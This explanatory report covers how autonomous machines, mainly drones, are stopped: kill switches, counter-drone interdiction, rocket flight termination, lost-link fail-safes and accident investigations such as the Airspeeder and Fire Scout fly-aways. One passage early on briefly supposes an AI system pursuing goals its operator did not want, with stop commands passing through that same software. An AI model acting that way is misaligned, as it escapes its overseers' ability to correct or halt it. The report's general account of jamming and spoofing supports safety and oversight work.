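# Shutting down and intercepting autonomous machines in the physical world: lessons from counter-drone experience

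## What it takes to stop a machine that is already moving

An autonomous system is a machine that senses and acts for some time without a person directing each movement. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and many drones fit the description. People sometimes have to stop one that is already moving, and they have had the most practice with drones. The Pentagon's counter-drone body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, released a handbook in July 2026. According to *Small Drones, Big Problems*, a trade-press account of the handbook in Inside Unmanned Systems, the task force counts as a drone any system that operates with nobody on board, in the air, on land, in water or in space. In ordinary use the word means a small unmanned aircraft, and nearly all the experience of stopping drones comes from those.

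The two broad ways to stop a moving machine are built-in stops and interdiction. A built-in stop is a function that the maker or operator put into the machine, and it works only if the machine still functions well enough to carry it out. The bluntest form is the kill switch, which cuts power or ends the flight at once on command. Interdiction means stopping the machine from outside, for example by drowning out its radio, catching it in a net or shooting it. It requires somebody within reach who has the right equipment and permission to use it. The *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Detection and Mitigation Systems Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of civil flying, includes Congress's definition of a counter-drone system as one that can lawfully and safely disable, disrupt or seize control of an unmanned aircraft. Taken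 literally, the word "safely" excludes a device that reliably stops drones but makes them fall onto a crowd.

Which method can help depends a good deal on why the machine has to stop. If a motor, a sensor or a piece of software has failed, everyone involved wants the machine down and a built-in stop is the natural tool, but the fault may have disabled the stop too. In England in 2019, an Airspeeder racing drone kept flying after its pilot used the kill switch. In a hijacking, the owner still wants to stop the machine, but this is harder because the owner can't be sure that commands are getting through or that nobody else is sending them.

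Someone who misuses a drone, for example by flying it over a packed stadium, can stop it but doesn't want to, so the police must either find that person or interdict the drone. The remaining reason is an AI system that pursues something its operator did not want. The operator is then willing to stop it and the radio may be working, but the order may have to pass through the same software whose choices caused the trouble. So far, there have been many drone cases of fault and misuse but very few of this last kind. Outside observers often can't tell which reason applies. A guard who sees an unknown drone over a fence, for example, usually can't tell whether it belongs to a lost hobbyist or a spy.

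### How a drone is directed

As early as 2013, in a notice on unmanned flights (*N 8900.227*), the FAA pointed out that taking the pilot out of the aircraft leads to a "significant reliance on the command and control link". In its glossary, the FAA divides that link into an uplink, which carries instructions to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back to the pilot.

According to the task force, radio control by a pilot is still the most common method. The pilot always needs the uplink to send commands and, once the drone is out of sight, also needs the downlink to receive its camera feed and reported position. Some pilots instead send commands over a mobile phone network, and others use a fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone, which removes the need for a radio link.

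A drone can also follow a stored route of points that the operator sets before take-off. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, calls this automatic flight. The drone needs to track its position, usually by satellite navigation, but it can keep flying without a link to its pilot. The pilot still needs the link to intervene. EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020) treats it as essential that the remote pilot can take control when something happens that the drone was not programmed to handle.

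In the remaining arrangement, onboard software directs the drone. EASA reserves the word "autonomous" for a drone that can fly safely without a pilot stepping in, using artificial intelligence to handle unforeseen emergencies. The agency bars such drones from its "open" category, which has the lightest checks, because they need more verification than that category provides. A drone that only recognises a target through its camera falls far short of EASA's definition, but it can still carry on without a pilot's commands, which is what matters to anyone trying to stop it. With good enough cameras and other sensors, onboard software may need neither a command link nor satellite navigation, though many designs use both when available.

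A single flight can combine these arrangements. A pilot may steer by hand for the first kilometre, switch to a stored route, and leave the landing to software. The effect of cutting the command link will therefore depend on when in the flight it is cut.

A satellite navigation receiver computes its position, speed and the time using only the signals it receives from satellites such as those of the American GPS or the European Galileo. Jamming drowns out the signals a machine needs, while spoofing sends false ones, so that the machine misjudges where it is. The Aviation Cyber Initiative's *Best Practices for Airport GPS Disruption Resiliency*, a guide for airport operators, says there is no common lexicon for such interference. The FAA uses "jamming" in its pilots' glossary only for interference with satellite navigation. Counter-drone specialists also apply it to interference with the command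 link, and that wider sense is the useful one for stopping drones. The Aviation Cyber Initiative counts the effect of solar flares as jamming, so jamming need not be hostile or even caused by people.

Jamming, which the task force compares to fog on a road, degrades a drone's connection to its pilot but doesn't damage the aircraft. A drone may be able to work around the jamming, and some manufacturers now build drones specifically to withstand it. Spoofing leaves the receiver working but makes it report a false position. The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reproduces FAA guidance warning pilots that the effects of spoofing can be delayed and can outlast the false signals. A drone can at least detect that it has lost its position, but if it has a false one, it may carry out its emergency routine as designed in the wrong place.

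A machine that no longer receives its operator's commands is said to have lost link. The FAA's definition includes the expectation that the aircraft will then perform a predictable or planned manoeuvre. This is a form of fail-safe behaviour, which is whatever a machine is set to do by itself after a fault or a lost link, such as landing or returning home. As a last resort, the FAA says the flight must be terminated if the pilot cannot re-establish the link.

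All of this aims at a safe state, in which the stopped machine endangers nobody and can stay as it is. Many household machines are safe once they are off, so it's easy to forget that these are separate conditions. A bench saw is safe when its blade stops turning, but a drone a hundred metres up has to be on the ground, clear of people and traffic, before its motors stop.

### Five steps, and the arithmetic of a chain

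Stopping a machine takes five steps, whether the stop comes from a switch or a net. Someone has to notice the problem, identify the machine, make an authorized decision to stop it, carry out the stop, and bring the machine to a safe state. The FAA's advisory committee, which drew on more than fifty groups from aviation, policing and the drone industry, used three functions: detect, identify and mitigate. It concluded that these core functions are largely the same everywhere, though it had initially expected chemical plants, prisons and stadiums to need different plans. The five-step list treats the decision and the safe state as separate steps because a stop that works technically can still fail at either one.

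Stopping a machine requires identifying it as well as noticing it. In December 2023, unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, and the US Air Force had to move the base's F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could establish what was flying, who was flying it or why. Without that information, nobody had much basis for the later steps in stopping the drones.

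Responders may lack the legal authority to stop a drone even when the facts are clear. When the FAA committee reported in January 2024, Congress had authorized only the federal departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security to counter drones. A city police force that saw a drone circling a stadium could lawfully do very little to stop it in the air. In December 2025, Congress extended the power to state and local forces that meet training requirements, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026).

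Delivering the stop can also fail. In October 2025 US forces tested layered defences against groups of drones at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with pilots controlling the drones by radio, stored route, mobile network and fibre-optic cable. The task force found that jammers can have limited range, and that drones can be hard to capture with nets or, at night, to hit with rifles. A stop can also work but come too late. The task force points out that someone who wants to disrupt an event may need only to force the closure of the airspace, in which case destroying the drone an hour later doesn't prevent the disruption.

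An operator stopping their own drone goes through the same steps, though most are shorter. They can see the problem on the downlink, usually know which machine it is, and can often decide alone. Nearly all the difficulty is in getting the command through and in what the drone does next.

Because the steps form a chain, their chances multiply. Suppose that each step succeeds 95% of the time and that failures are independent, meaning that trouble at one step makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five succeed is

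0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or about 77%. Five steps that each look reliable add up to a stop that fails nearly one time in four. To get the whole chain to 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time. And a single weak step drags everything down: if identification works only half the time and the other four steps stay at 95%, the total falls to about 41%.

The figure is only an illustration, because the 95% is assumed, not measured, and real failures are often linked. For example, hills and buildings that hide a drone from radar can also weaken the network that should carry the alarm. Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026), a short review of the task force's handbook, says that equipment that works well on a test range often fails in the field because planners rarely model sensor placement, radio conditions and network delays together.

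Linked failures can make the chain's success rate higher or lower than 77%. If each step still fails 5% of the time overall, the chain can succeed anywhere from 75% of the time, when no two failures fall on the same occasion, to 95%, when they all do. Linked failures do harm in two other ways. First, the figures for each step may come from good conditions. If darkness, bad weather or a crowded radio spectrum lowers every step to 80% at once, the chain succeeds only about a third of the time. Second, linked failures make a second try less useful. An independent second attempt would raise 77% to about 95%, but an attempt that fails for the same reason as the first adds almost nothing. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the task force, says in the War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Publishes Counter-Drone Handbook* that there is "no silver bullet" and calls for a layered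 defence. By this arithmetic, the layers help to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

### Drones as evidence

The first reason to learn from drones is that there are so many of them. The FAA put the US fleet of small drones at more than 2.4 million at the start of 2023, over ten times the 216,465 crewed aircraft. Attempts to stop them are therefore common too. For the 2026 football World Cup, the FAA set up nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions around stadiums, hotels and training grounds. *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) reported that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the no-drone zones. The U.S. Department of Transportation counted more than 700 seizures across the 11 American host cities.

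The 44% ratio of seizures to detections is not a success rate. A pilot who turned back after a warning would count as a detection but not a seizure, even though the warning worked. A seizure may also mean that officers found the pilot on the ground, and the department did not break its total down by method. The counts show that authorities now deal with hundreds of unwanted drones within a few weeks, but they are much weaker evidence of how well any particular way of stopping a drone works.

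Drone cases are also useful to study because some are officially investigated. The United States and many other countries treat an unmanned aircraft as an aircraft, so the investigators who examine crashes of crewed aircraft can also examine serious drone accidents, and they publish their findings. Researchers have collected cases too. The European project COURAGEOUS, which developed a common test method for counter-drone equipment, gathered 823 incidents from around the world, according to C-UAS Hub's *Project COURAGEOUS publishes pre-standard for counter-UAS testing methodology*.

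People steered most of the drones in these cases, which weakens the comparison with other autonomous machines in at least two ways. Cutting the control link works on such a drone because the pilot can no longer steer it, and police can also look for the pilot. Neither helps much against a machine that makes its decisions on board, since it loses little when the link is cut. The experience therefore applies better to identification, authority and the physical dangers of stopping a machine than to the behaviour of a machine that chooses its own actions.

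Armed forces keep much of their test data secret, and manufacturers publish what suits them. In October 2023 the Belgian Royal Military Academy held a trial to develop a standard test. This mattered because several companies were claiming that their equipment detects 90% or 95% of drones (Savage, 2023, in Janes). Geert De Cubber, who coordinates the COURAGEOUS project, called the lack of standard methods for assessing such equipment a "critical gap" in remarks published by Unmanned Airspace.

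The largest numbers come from war, but they are hard to use here. The task force cites estimates that only 20 to 40% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera, hit their targets. The rest include drones that Russian forces jammed or shot down, drones that broke, and drones whose pilots missed, so the estimates don't show how many the enemy stopped.

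## Kill switches built into the machine

In 2019 an Airspeeder racing drone did not respond to its kill switch. The case is useful evidence because investigators had the wreckage, a sister aircraft, film from several cameras and the maker's safety paperwork. The fullest account is *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

### The flight at Goodwood

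Alauda Racing, an Australian company, built the Mk II drone as a three-quarter-scale version of a planned racing aircraft that would carry a person. The drone had four electric motors, measured 3 m by 1.5 m and weighed 95 kg. The company consisted of a chief executive, one permanent employee and several part-time university students. On 4 July 2019 it flew the drone at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex in front of about 200 invited guests, most of them on a roof terrace. A public event about a nautical mile away had drawn a reported 35,000 people.

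The crew tested the kill switch before take-off and it worked. About 65 seconds into the flight, the drone levelled off without a command from the pilot. He told the colleague next to him, whose job was to operate the switch. The colleague tried the switch, and the drone began to climb.

When the Mk II lost its link, its control system held the last throttle setting and kept the aircraft level. The drone had been climbing into a turn, so it went on climbing, at first by about 2,000 feet a minute. The pilot told the guests to take cover, and the aerodrome warned air traffic control. Just over four minutes later the drone reached about 8,000 feet, in airspace where airliners bound for Gatwick circle while they wait to land. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a wheat field, 875 m from its takeoff point and 40 m from the nearest house.

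Nobody was hurt, which the AAIB put down to "providence". The wind was light, and a stronger one could have carried the drone over Chichester. The investigators calculated that it hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy. A blunt 5 kg object falling 3 m, with only about 140 joules, can kill, according to a method the oil and gas industry uses for dropped objects.

### How the switch worked

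To stop the motors, a crew member had to type a command into a laptop. A transmitter connected to the laptop by cable sent the command to a receiver on the drone, which opened a relay (an electrically operated switch) and cut power to the flight controller. Without instructions from the controller, the motors would stop. This required a working transmitter, a clear radio path and a receiver with power. If the receiver lost power, the relay stayed closed and the drone kept flying.

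Alauda chose this arrangement so that a fault in the kill switch wouldn't bring down a healthy aircraft. The aim was sensible, but the arrangement meant that nobody could tell a broken switch from a working one until they needed it. The radio link also ran only from the ground to the drone, so the drone couldn't report that it had stopped receiving, and the crew couldn't know whether the switch was still in radio range.

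The kill switch had its own battery and radio system, separate from those the pilot used to steer. But its receiver sat in the same box as the flight controller, and both depended on the same relay. The day before, the box had been in the sister aircraft when that aircraft lost power and landed hard. The crew then moved the box to the accident aircraft without inspecting it in detail, so the impact could have damaged both the receiver and the flight controller.

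In its application to fly, the company described its flight controls and kill switch as providing "a huge level of built-in technical redundancy". The AAIB rejected this description. A redundant system keeps working after one part fails, but the Mk II had only one working means of steering and one of stopping. The company had also promised in its paperwork that every spotter would have a kill switch, but the crew had only one on the day.

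The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) knew that the drone could not track its own position or return home automatically. It therefore allowed flights only over a cleared area, sized on the assumption that the crew could use the kill switch to crash the drone inside it. The company's risk assessment rated a radio failure as potentially catastrophic but "improbable", and listed the kill switch among the safeguards. It did not cover what would happen if the kill switch failed too. The CAA approved the flights without inspecting the aircraft.

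### What the investigators could not establish

The AAIB concluded that the pilot lost control because the radio link failed, probably through interference or a fault in the onboard electronics. It could not tell which, partly because the drone carried no flight recorder.

There is some evidence for each explanation. The pilot's transmitter used a radio band that UK rules do not allow for airborne use, and far less power than on Alauda's flights in Australia. Alauda's own investigation blamed a frequency conflict. But a specialist found that the circuit boards failed every class of an industry workmanship standard, and Alauda had never tested them for vibration or shock.

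The kill switch's failure is even harder to explain. The investigators found that the relay and one of the battery leads had come off its circuit board, and the loss of either would have disabled the switch. After they reattached both parts, the switch worked in every test. But the parts may have come off in flight or when the drone hit the ground, and a bench test can't show whether the command reached the drone as it flew away.

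Accounts also differed on whether the crew had used the switch. In its occurrence report, filed 48 days after the accident, Alauda said the crew had chosen not to use it because the drone was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed a different sequence of events, and the company could not establish where the earlier version came from. The AAIB accepted that the crew operated the switch and that it had no effect.

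### Stops that act when something goes missing

Designers can also build a machine so that it stops if it loses power or a signal. Heavy lorries have brakes that work this way. Springs push the brakes on and air pressure holds them off, so the lorry stops if an air line bursts.

The equivalent on the Mk II would have been a relay that needed power to stay closed. The AAIB thought this preferable because a kill switch that lost power would then have dropped the drone inside the cleared area. Whether it would have prevented the accident depends on what went wrong. If the switch lost power in flight, the relay would have opened and stopped the motors. If the switch still had power but never received the crew's command, the relay would have stayed closed and the drone would still have flown away.

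If a stop command might not arrive, the machine has to be built to stop when it loses its control signal. The AAIB also suggested that the drone should have triggered its own kill switch as soon as it lost the pilot's link. The shutdown would then not have depended on the laptop, the typing or the second radio path. It would also have saved the seconds that the pilot needed to recognise the problem and tell his colleague, during which a drone at display speed travels a long way.

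The disadvantage is that such a machine also stops when it shouldn't. A brief radio dropout would have crashed Alauda's 95 kg drone. Alauda preferred to let it fly on while people moved out of the way and the pilot tried to reconnect. The AAIB accepted that this might save the aircraft, but thought an immediate crash in an empty area was better than a fly-away near a town and a large public event. Over a crowd, flying on could easily be the better option. The choice is easier for designers of machines on the ground, since an unwanted emergency stop on a factory robot usually only causes a delay.

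Using several stop channels can reduce both missed stops and needless ones. Suppose each channel fails to stop the machine in 1% of emergencies and stops it needlessly on 1% of flights, and that the channels fail independently.

| Arrangement | Fails to stop in an emergency | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can stop the machine | 0.01% | about 2% |
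| Two channels, both must agree | about 2% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two must agree | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

These figures are invented, and linked failures would change them. Suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures to stop come from a cause that disables every channel at once, such as a hard landing or a radio dead spot. Two channels, either of which can stop the machine, now fail together with probability

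(0.009)² + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%, which is eleven times worse than the 0.01% in the table. Adding a third or a tenth channel of the same kind can't bring the figure below 0.1%, because the shared cause disables those too. As with layered defences, the channels need to fail for different reasons, which here means separate boxes, separate power and different ways of sensing trouble.

For a drone like the Mk II, the shared causes matter even more than this suggests, because its crew would need the kill switch mainly when the pilot's radio had already failed. A switch that works on 99% of ordinary days could be much less reliable then, since whatever disabled the pilot's radio may also be disabling the switch's.

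### How rockets do it

Launch companies have faced the same problem for decades with much larger machines. A rocket that veers off course can reach a town within minutes, so many carry a flight termination system, which ends the flight, often by setting off explosives that rupture the fuel tanks. An explosion at the wrong moment can also kill people, so the system can't be triggered by every power failure, as a lorry's brakes are. The US rules therefore relied mainly on duplication and separation to make the system reliable.

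Those rules required that no single failure could prevent the system from working or set it off in a way that endangered the public. Duplicate components had to be structurally, electrically and mechanically separate. The Mk II's kill switch would have failed to meet these requirements in several ways, starting with its reliance on one box and one relay.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also required the system on the rocket and the ground system that sent it commands to each have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a 95% confidence level. If the two systems fail independently and each only just meets the requirement, a commanded stop works about 99.8% of the time.

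More recent rules for rockets require more reliable safety systems when a failure would endanger more people. According to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025), the requirement depends on the average number of casualties expected if the rocket fails in a reasonably foreseeable way. If that number is above 0.01 for areas outside the operator's control, or one casualty per hundred such failures, an operator that relies on ending the flight must have a "highly reliable" safety system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding standard applies. The AAIB noted that UK rules contained no build or reliability standard for a drone of the Airspeeder's size.

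Even a system built on these principles can work more slowly than expected. On 20 April 2023 the American company SpaceX made the first full test flight of Starship, its largest rocket, from the Texas coast. The rocket caught fire, lost control of its engines and began to tumble. Onboard software detected that it was off course and issued the command to destroy it. The rocket broke up after an "unexpected delay", according to an FAA letter quoted by the Texas news site MyRGV.

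SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the delay between the destruct command and the break-up at 40 seconds, as Space.com reported in *SpaceX should be ready to launch Starship again*. According to the company's statement, which Tesla Oracle reposted, the rocket broke up 237 seconds after engine ignition and all the detonators had fired as expected. If Musk's figure is right, the command came about 197 seconds after ignition. That fits the account in Aerospace America of an outside engineer, Charlie Garcia of Agile Space Industries, who saw venting in the video just after the three-minute mark and thought it might be the charges going off without destroying the rocket.

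So the detection, the decision and the firing all seem to have worked, but the rocket stayed in one piece at first. In the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX’s Starship initially failed to self-destruct, Musk says in autopsy*, Musk said the structure was stronger than the company had expected, and that the rocket's fall back into thicker air probably helped to destroy it. Duplicate detonators protect against one failing to fire, but they help little if every charge was designed around the same mistaken estimate of the tanks' strength.

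The FAA (2023) closed the investigation with 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. SpaceX fitted larger charges. On the second flight, in November 2023, mission control lost contact with the upper stage and the system triggered automatically, according to OPB's *A 'successful failure'* (2023). The system triggered automatically again in January 2025, a few minutes after fires had cut off communication with the upper stage, according to Space.com's *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*. On both flights, a stop command from the ground might never have reached the rocket.

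### How many tests are enough

A figure such as "0.999 at 95% confidence" has a precise meaning, and it is much harder to demonstrate than it looks. Suppose that a switch works with probability R each time, and that trials are independent. The chance that it works in all of n trials is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence, a tester who has seen no failures needs enough trials that a switch of exactly that reliability would have had at most a 5% chance of such a perfect run:

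Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For R = 0.99 the formula gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials. For R = 0.999 it gives 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995. Each additional nine multiplies the number of trials by about ten. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim of 99%.

The 95% means that a switch less than 99% reliable would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the switch is at least 99% reliable, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

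By the same formula, a few successes prove little. The Airspeeder's pre-flight check was a single successful trial, which on its own supports a claim of only 5% reliability at the usual confidence level. The two later Starship activations, on their own, would support about 22%, and ten successes in a row would support about 74%. Engineers also have evidence from the design and from each component's record, and a pre-flight check is still worth doing because it catches a switch that has already failed.

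No launch company will destroy 2,995 rockets to test a kill switch. The Code of Federal Regulations instead required an analysis demonstrating the predicted reliability, based on a statistically valid model that accurately represented the system and accounted for single points of failure. This makes the requirement practicable, but the result depends on the quality of the model. For example, a calculation that ended when the detonators fired would have counted the April 2023 flight as a success.

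The trials also have to resemble a real emergency. Alauda's crew routinely used the kill switch on the ground to make the drone safe to handle, so it may have worked many times before the accident, but only at close range and with the drone sitting still. In flight, the switch had to work at a distance, in a vibrating aircraft, with an aluminium frame around the receiver. The day before the accident, the crew did a radio survey by walking the control box to the edges of the flying area, but the box was outside the aircraft and they checked only the pilot's link. The kill switch used a different radio system, and nobody tested its range.

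Suppose a switch works 99.9% of the time on the ground but only half the time in flight. It would have about a 74% chance of passing 299 ground tests in a row, and a tester who then announced 99% reliability would be badly wrong about flight, the only situation that matters. More ground tests would add almost no information about how the switch performs in flight, whereas five tests in realistic flight conditions would produce at least one failure about 97% of the time.

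A test shows only that a switch worked at that moment. A fault that develops afterwards stays hidden until the next test or emergency. If a switch fails once in 100 hours of use on average and the crew check it every 10 hours, it will be dead for roughly 5% of the time without anyone knowing. A two-way link that reports continuously would reveal a lost connection within seconds, but it wouldn't prove that the relay will open.

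The AAIB made 15 safety recommendations, several of them about these gaps. In one, it asked Alauda to design and test its aircraft to proper standards. The company said it had already drawn up 53 improvements, and it replaced the Mk II with a larger model. In another, the AAIB asked EASA for design and reliability standards covering any drone that can strike with more than 80 joules. The other 13 went to the CAA.

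All 13 are now closed. The Civil Aviation Authority's published follow-up lists nine responses as adequate, three as partially adequate and one as not adequate. Some responses were rated adequate without a new rule. When the AAIB asked for a minimum standard for onboard safety systems, for example, the authority replied that it was still watching industry standards develop. It also agreed to inspect and test-fly large one-off aircraft like the Airspeeder before approving them, but not every unfamiliar drone.

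The response listed as not adequate concerned radio surveys. The AAIB wanted operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link to send the authority a survey report for review. The authority answered that UK law did not require this and that its guidance advised operators to keep records.

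## What a drone does when it loses its radio link

The Airspeeder kept its last throttle setting when it lost its link. Most drones have a more useful fail-safe routine, and some developers publish how theirs work. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots (the programs that keep a drone stable and steer it), follow roughly the same sequence. The autopilot detects that the signals have stopped, usually waits briefly, selects a response the operator set before the flight, and carries it out with whatever sensors still work.

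### From silence to response

Radio links often drop out briefly, so an autopilot treats a link as lost only after a set period without a signal. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a drone under manual control keeps following the pilot's last stick positions until that period ends, so the period has to be short. A drone flying at 90 km/h travels 25 m every second.

Sometimes the autopilot doesn't detect that the radio link is lost. It gets the pilot's commands through a receiver on the drone, and most new receivers stop sending when they lose the transmitter's signal. But ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* warns that some cheap ones keep repeating the last command they received. The fail-safe routine then never starts, even if it works properly, because the autopilot is still receiving commands.

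Many drones also have a separate data link to a ground station, usually a laptop or tablet. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists some ordinary ways to lose it: the operator switches the station off, the drone flies out of range, a radio loses power or a wire comes loose. The autopilot can't distinguish these causes from each other, or from jamming, by the loss of signal alone. The operator therefore has to choose a single response in advance, even though different causes might call for different responses.

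By default, PX4 first holds the drone where it is for a set time, hovering if it has rotors or circling if it has fixed wings. This gives the pilot a chance to notice and take over. A longer wait suits long-range flights, where the link comes and goes, but it uses more battery and keeps a faulty drone in the air longer.

PX4 ranks its responses by severity, from a warning, through hovering, returning and landing, to stopping the motors. If two problems call for different responses, the drone carries out the more severe one. For example, if an operator has chosen "return" for a lost controller and "land" for a lost ground station, a drone that loses both will land.

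The choice also depends on what the drone can still measure. A drone that has lost its pilot first tries to return, which requires a valid map position and a stored home point. If it lacks either, it tries to land using a rougher estimate of its own movement. Without that estimate, it just descends.

A pilot doesn't necessarily regain control when the radio link comes back. An ArduPilot copter that has started to return home keeps returning until the pilot switches it to another flight mode. This prevents an unstable link from repeatedly switching control between the pilot and the return-home routine, but a pilot who doesn't know about it may think the controls still aren't working.

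According to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, the failsafe routine won't detect an autopilot hardware failure, malfunctioning software or a dead motor. For operators who want more protection, ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes an option in which a second processor ends the flight if the main one stops communicating with it.

### What each response assumes

Hovering makes sense if the link is likely to come back soon. The drone needs a decent position estimate, since otherwise it drifts with the wind. Hovering also uses battery, so if the link stays down, the drone will have to do something else before the battery runs out, with less energy left to do it.

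Landing on the spot gets the drone out of the air quickly and doesn't require a clear path home. It is only safe if the ground below is clear, which a basic landing routine does not check. A drone that lands as designed can still hurt someone on a motorway or playground, or sink in a lake. If it has no position estimate, the wind can also push it sideways on the way down.

Returning home is often the best choice because the operator has picked the landing place and can usually keep it clear. But it depends on the drone knowing its position, having the correct home point stored, and having enough battery and a path without obstacles. Spoofing gives the drone a false position, and jamming alone has sent strike drones off course in war.

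PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time is only just enough for the trip. If the battery doesn't supply the data needed to estimate that time, this function never triggers, and the pilot isn't warned that it is unavailable. A simpler check on the battery's charge still works, but it doesn't account for the drone's distance from home.

Some operators let the drone continue its route. ArduPilot allows this for a stored mission, and PX4 lets operators ignore a lost link in chosen flight modes. For a delivery drone on a surveyed route over fields and a river, continuing can be safer than landing in an unchecked spot. But operators who choose this are assuming that only the radio has failed. If the operator was trying to stop the drone because its route was wrong or its sensors were faulty, continuing is the worst choice.

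Cutting power works even if the drone has no position fix, battery or working motors, so it remains available when everything else has failed. It is safe only if the ground is empty below the drone and for some distance ahead. PX4 leaves automatic flight termination off by default because of the danger.

PX4 lets a pilot undo the kill switch within five seconds, after which the motors stay off. A drone in free fall drops more than 120 m in five seconds, so this mostly helps a pilot who hits the switch by mistake and reverses it at once.

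### How far a drone travels after a power cut

A drone that loses power keeps its forward speed while it falls. If we ignore air resistance, the time it takes to fall depends only on its height, and the distance it covers is

distance = speed × √(2 × height / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From 20 m, the fall takes √(40 / 9.81) ≈ 2.02 seconds, so a drone flying level at 25 m/s comes down about 50 m further on. From 120 m, it takes about 4.95 seconds and comes down about 124 m further on.

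| Height at power cut | Time to fall | Distance at 10 m/s | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 20 m | 50 m |
| 60 m | 3.5 s | 35 m | 87 m |
| 120 m | 4.9 s | 49 m | 124 m |

Halving a drone's speed halves the distance it travels forward as it falls, while halving its height reduces that distance by only about 29%. So a drone that can still brake should do so before cutting its motors, if there is time.

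In still air, drag usually shortens these distances, but a tailwind can lengthen them. The formula doesn't apply to a drone with wings, which may glide much further. It also leaves out the distance the drone covers while the pilot reacts, before the power goes off.

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010 an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. It should have returned to the airfield and landed. Instead it flew about 20 nautical miles (37 km) the wrong way, into restricted airspace near Washington, as FlightGlobal (2010) reported from the Navy's statement. The Fire Scout weighs up to 3,150 pounds (about 1,430 kg), according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

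The operators regained control of the helicopter by switching to another ground control station. AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reported that they had lost control for 20 minutes and that the helicopter never came within 40 miles of the capital. Air defence commanders were about to send up F-16 fighters. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who led them, said they had reviewed whether to shoot the helicopter down or let it run out of fuel and hope it crashed in a field, but were "not close" to shooting.

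The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft deviate from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week's reporting, said that a command had apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and that the software then dropped the routine. The Navy doesn't seem to have published a full investigation, so this account is less certain than the findings on the Airspeeder.

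If it is right, the flaw would have been very hard to find by testing. Someone who switched off the radio and watched the helicopter turn for home would have concluded that the routine worked. The failure occurred only if a command arrived at the moment of changeover, which is quite likely on a real link that fades in and out. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006.

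The fail-safe did work in part, because the helicopter's transponder, which identifies it to air traffic controllers, signalled that it had lost communications. The Navy was in touch with the FAA throughout, and it then restricted how the Fire Scout could fly and changed the software. An MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan had earlier also failed to follow its lost-link routine, and a US fighter shot it down before it could cross a border.

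### The parachute that came off in Zurich

In 2019 Swiss Post used drones made and flown by the American company Matternet to carry samples between hospitals and laboratories. Two of them cut their own power that year. Neither had lost its radio link, but both cases show how a drone's last resort works when software triggers it.

On 25 January, a drone over Lake Zurich lost its satellite positioning, very probably because of a short circuit. Its software went straight to the most drastic response, stopping the rotors and opening the parachute, and the drone came down in the lake. IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019), a notice from a postal industry body, said that the safety mechanisms had worked flawlessly. The parachute did open as designed, but the investigators later pointed out that the drone had still been flying stably and could in principle have landed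 under power.

The second case was more serious. On 9 May a drone was flying back empty from the University of Zurich to the University Hospital. About a minute after take-off it started to vibrate and pitch violently. In *Final Report No. 2390*, the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board said it could not establish why, though it considered a bird strike or a damaged propeller likely.

The drone had three motion sensors, but its software could use only two at a time. When those two disagreed, it could not tell which was wrong because it had no third reading to compare them with. Matternet had chosen the first and third sensors, which had agreed well in test flights that January. In the accident, the first and second sensors stayed close together while the third diverged. The disagreement passed a limit and automatically triggered the parachute. The person monitoring the flight could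 order the drone to hold, land or return, but the screen did not show the vibrations, and there was no time to step in.

The parachute shot out and the motors stopped, as designed. Then the cord between the parachute and the drone caught on a sharp edge of the frame and snapped. The drone, which weighed about 11 kg, fell roughly 100 m into a wood, about 50 m from a group of young children and two kindergarten teachers. Nobody was hurt. The drone was supposed to sound an alarm on the way down, but neither the children nor the teachers heard it.

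In the drone's log, the impact comes two seconds after the trigger. A fall from 100 m takes about 4.5 seconds, so either the height or the timing is wrong. If the height is correct, a drone flying at 13 to 17 m/s would have travelled about 59 to 77 m horizontally as it fell. The children were closer to the crash site than that, so a slightly earlier or later trigger could have changed whether the drone hit them.

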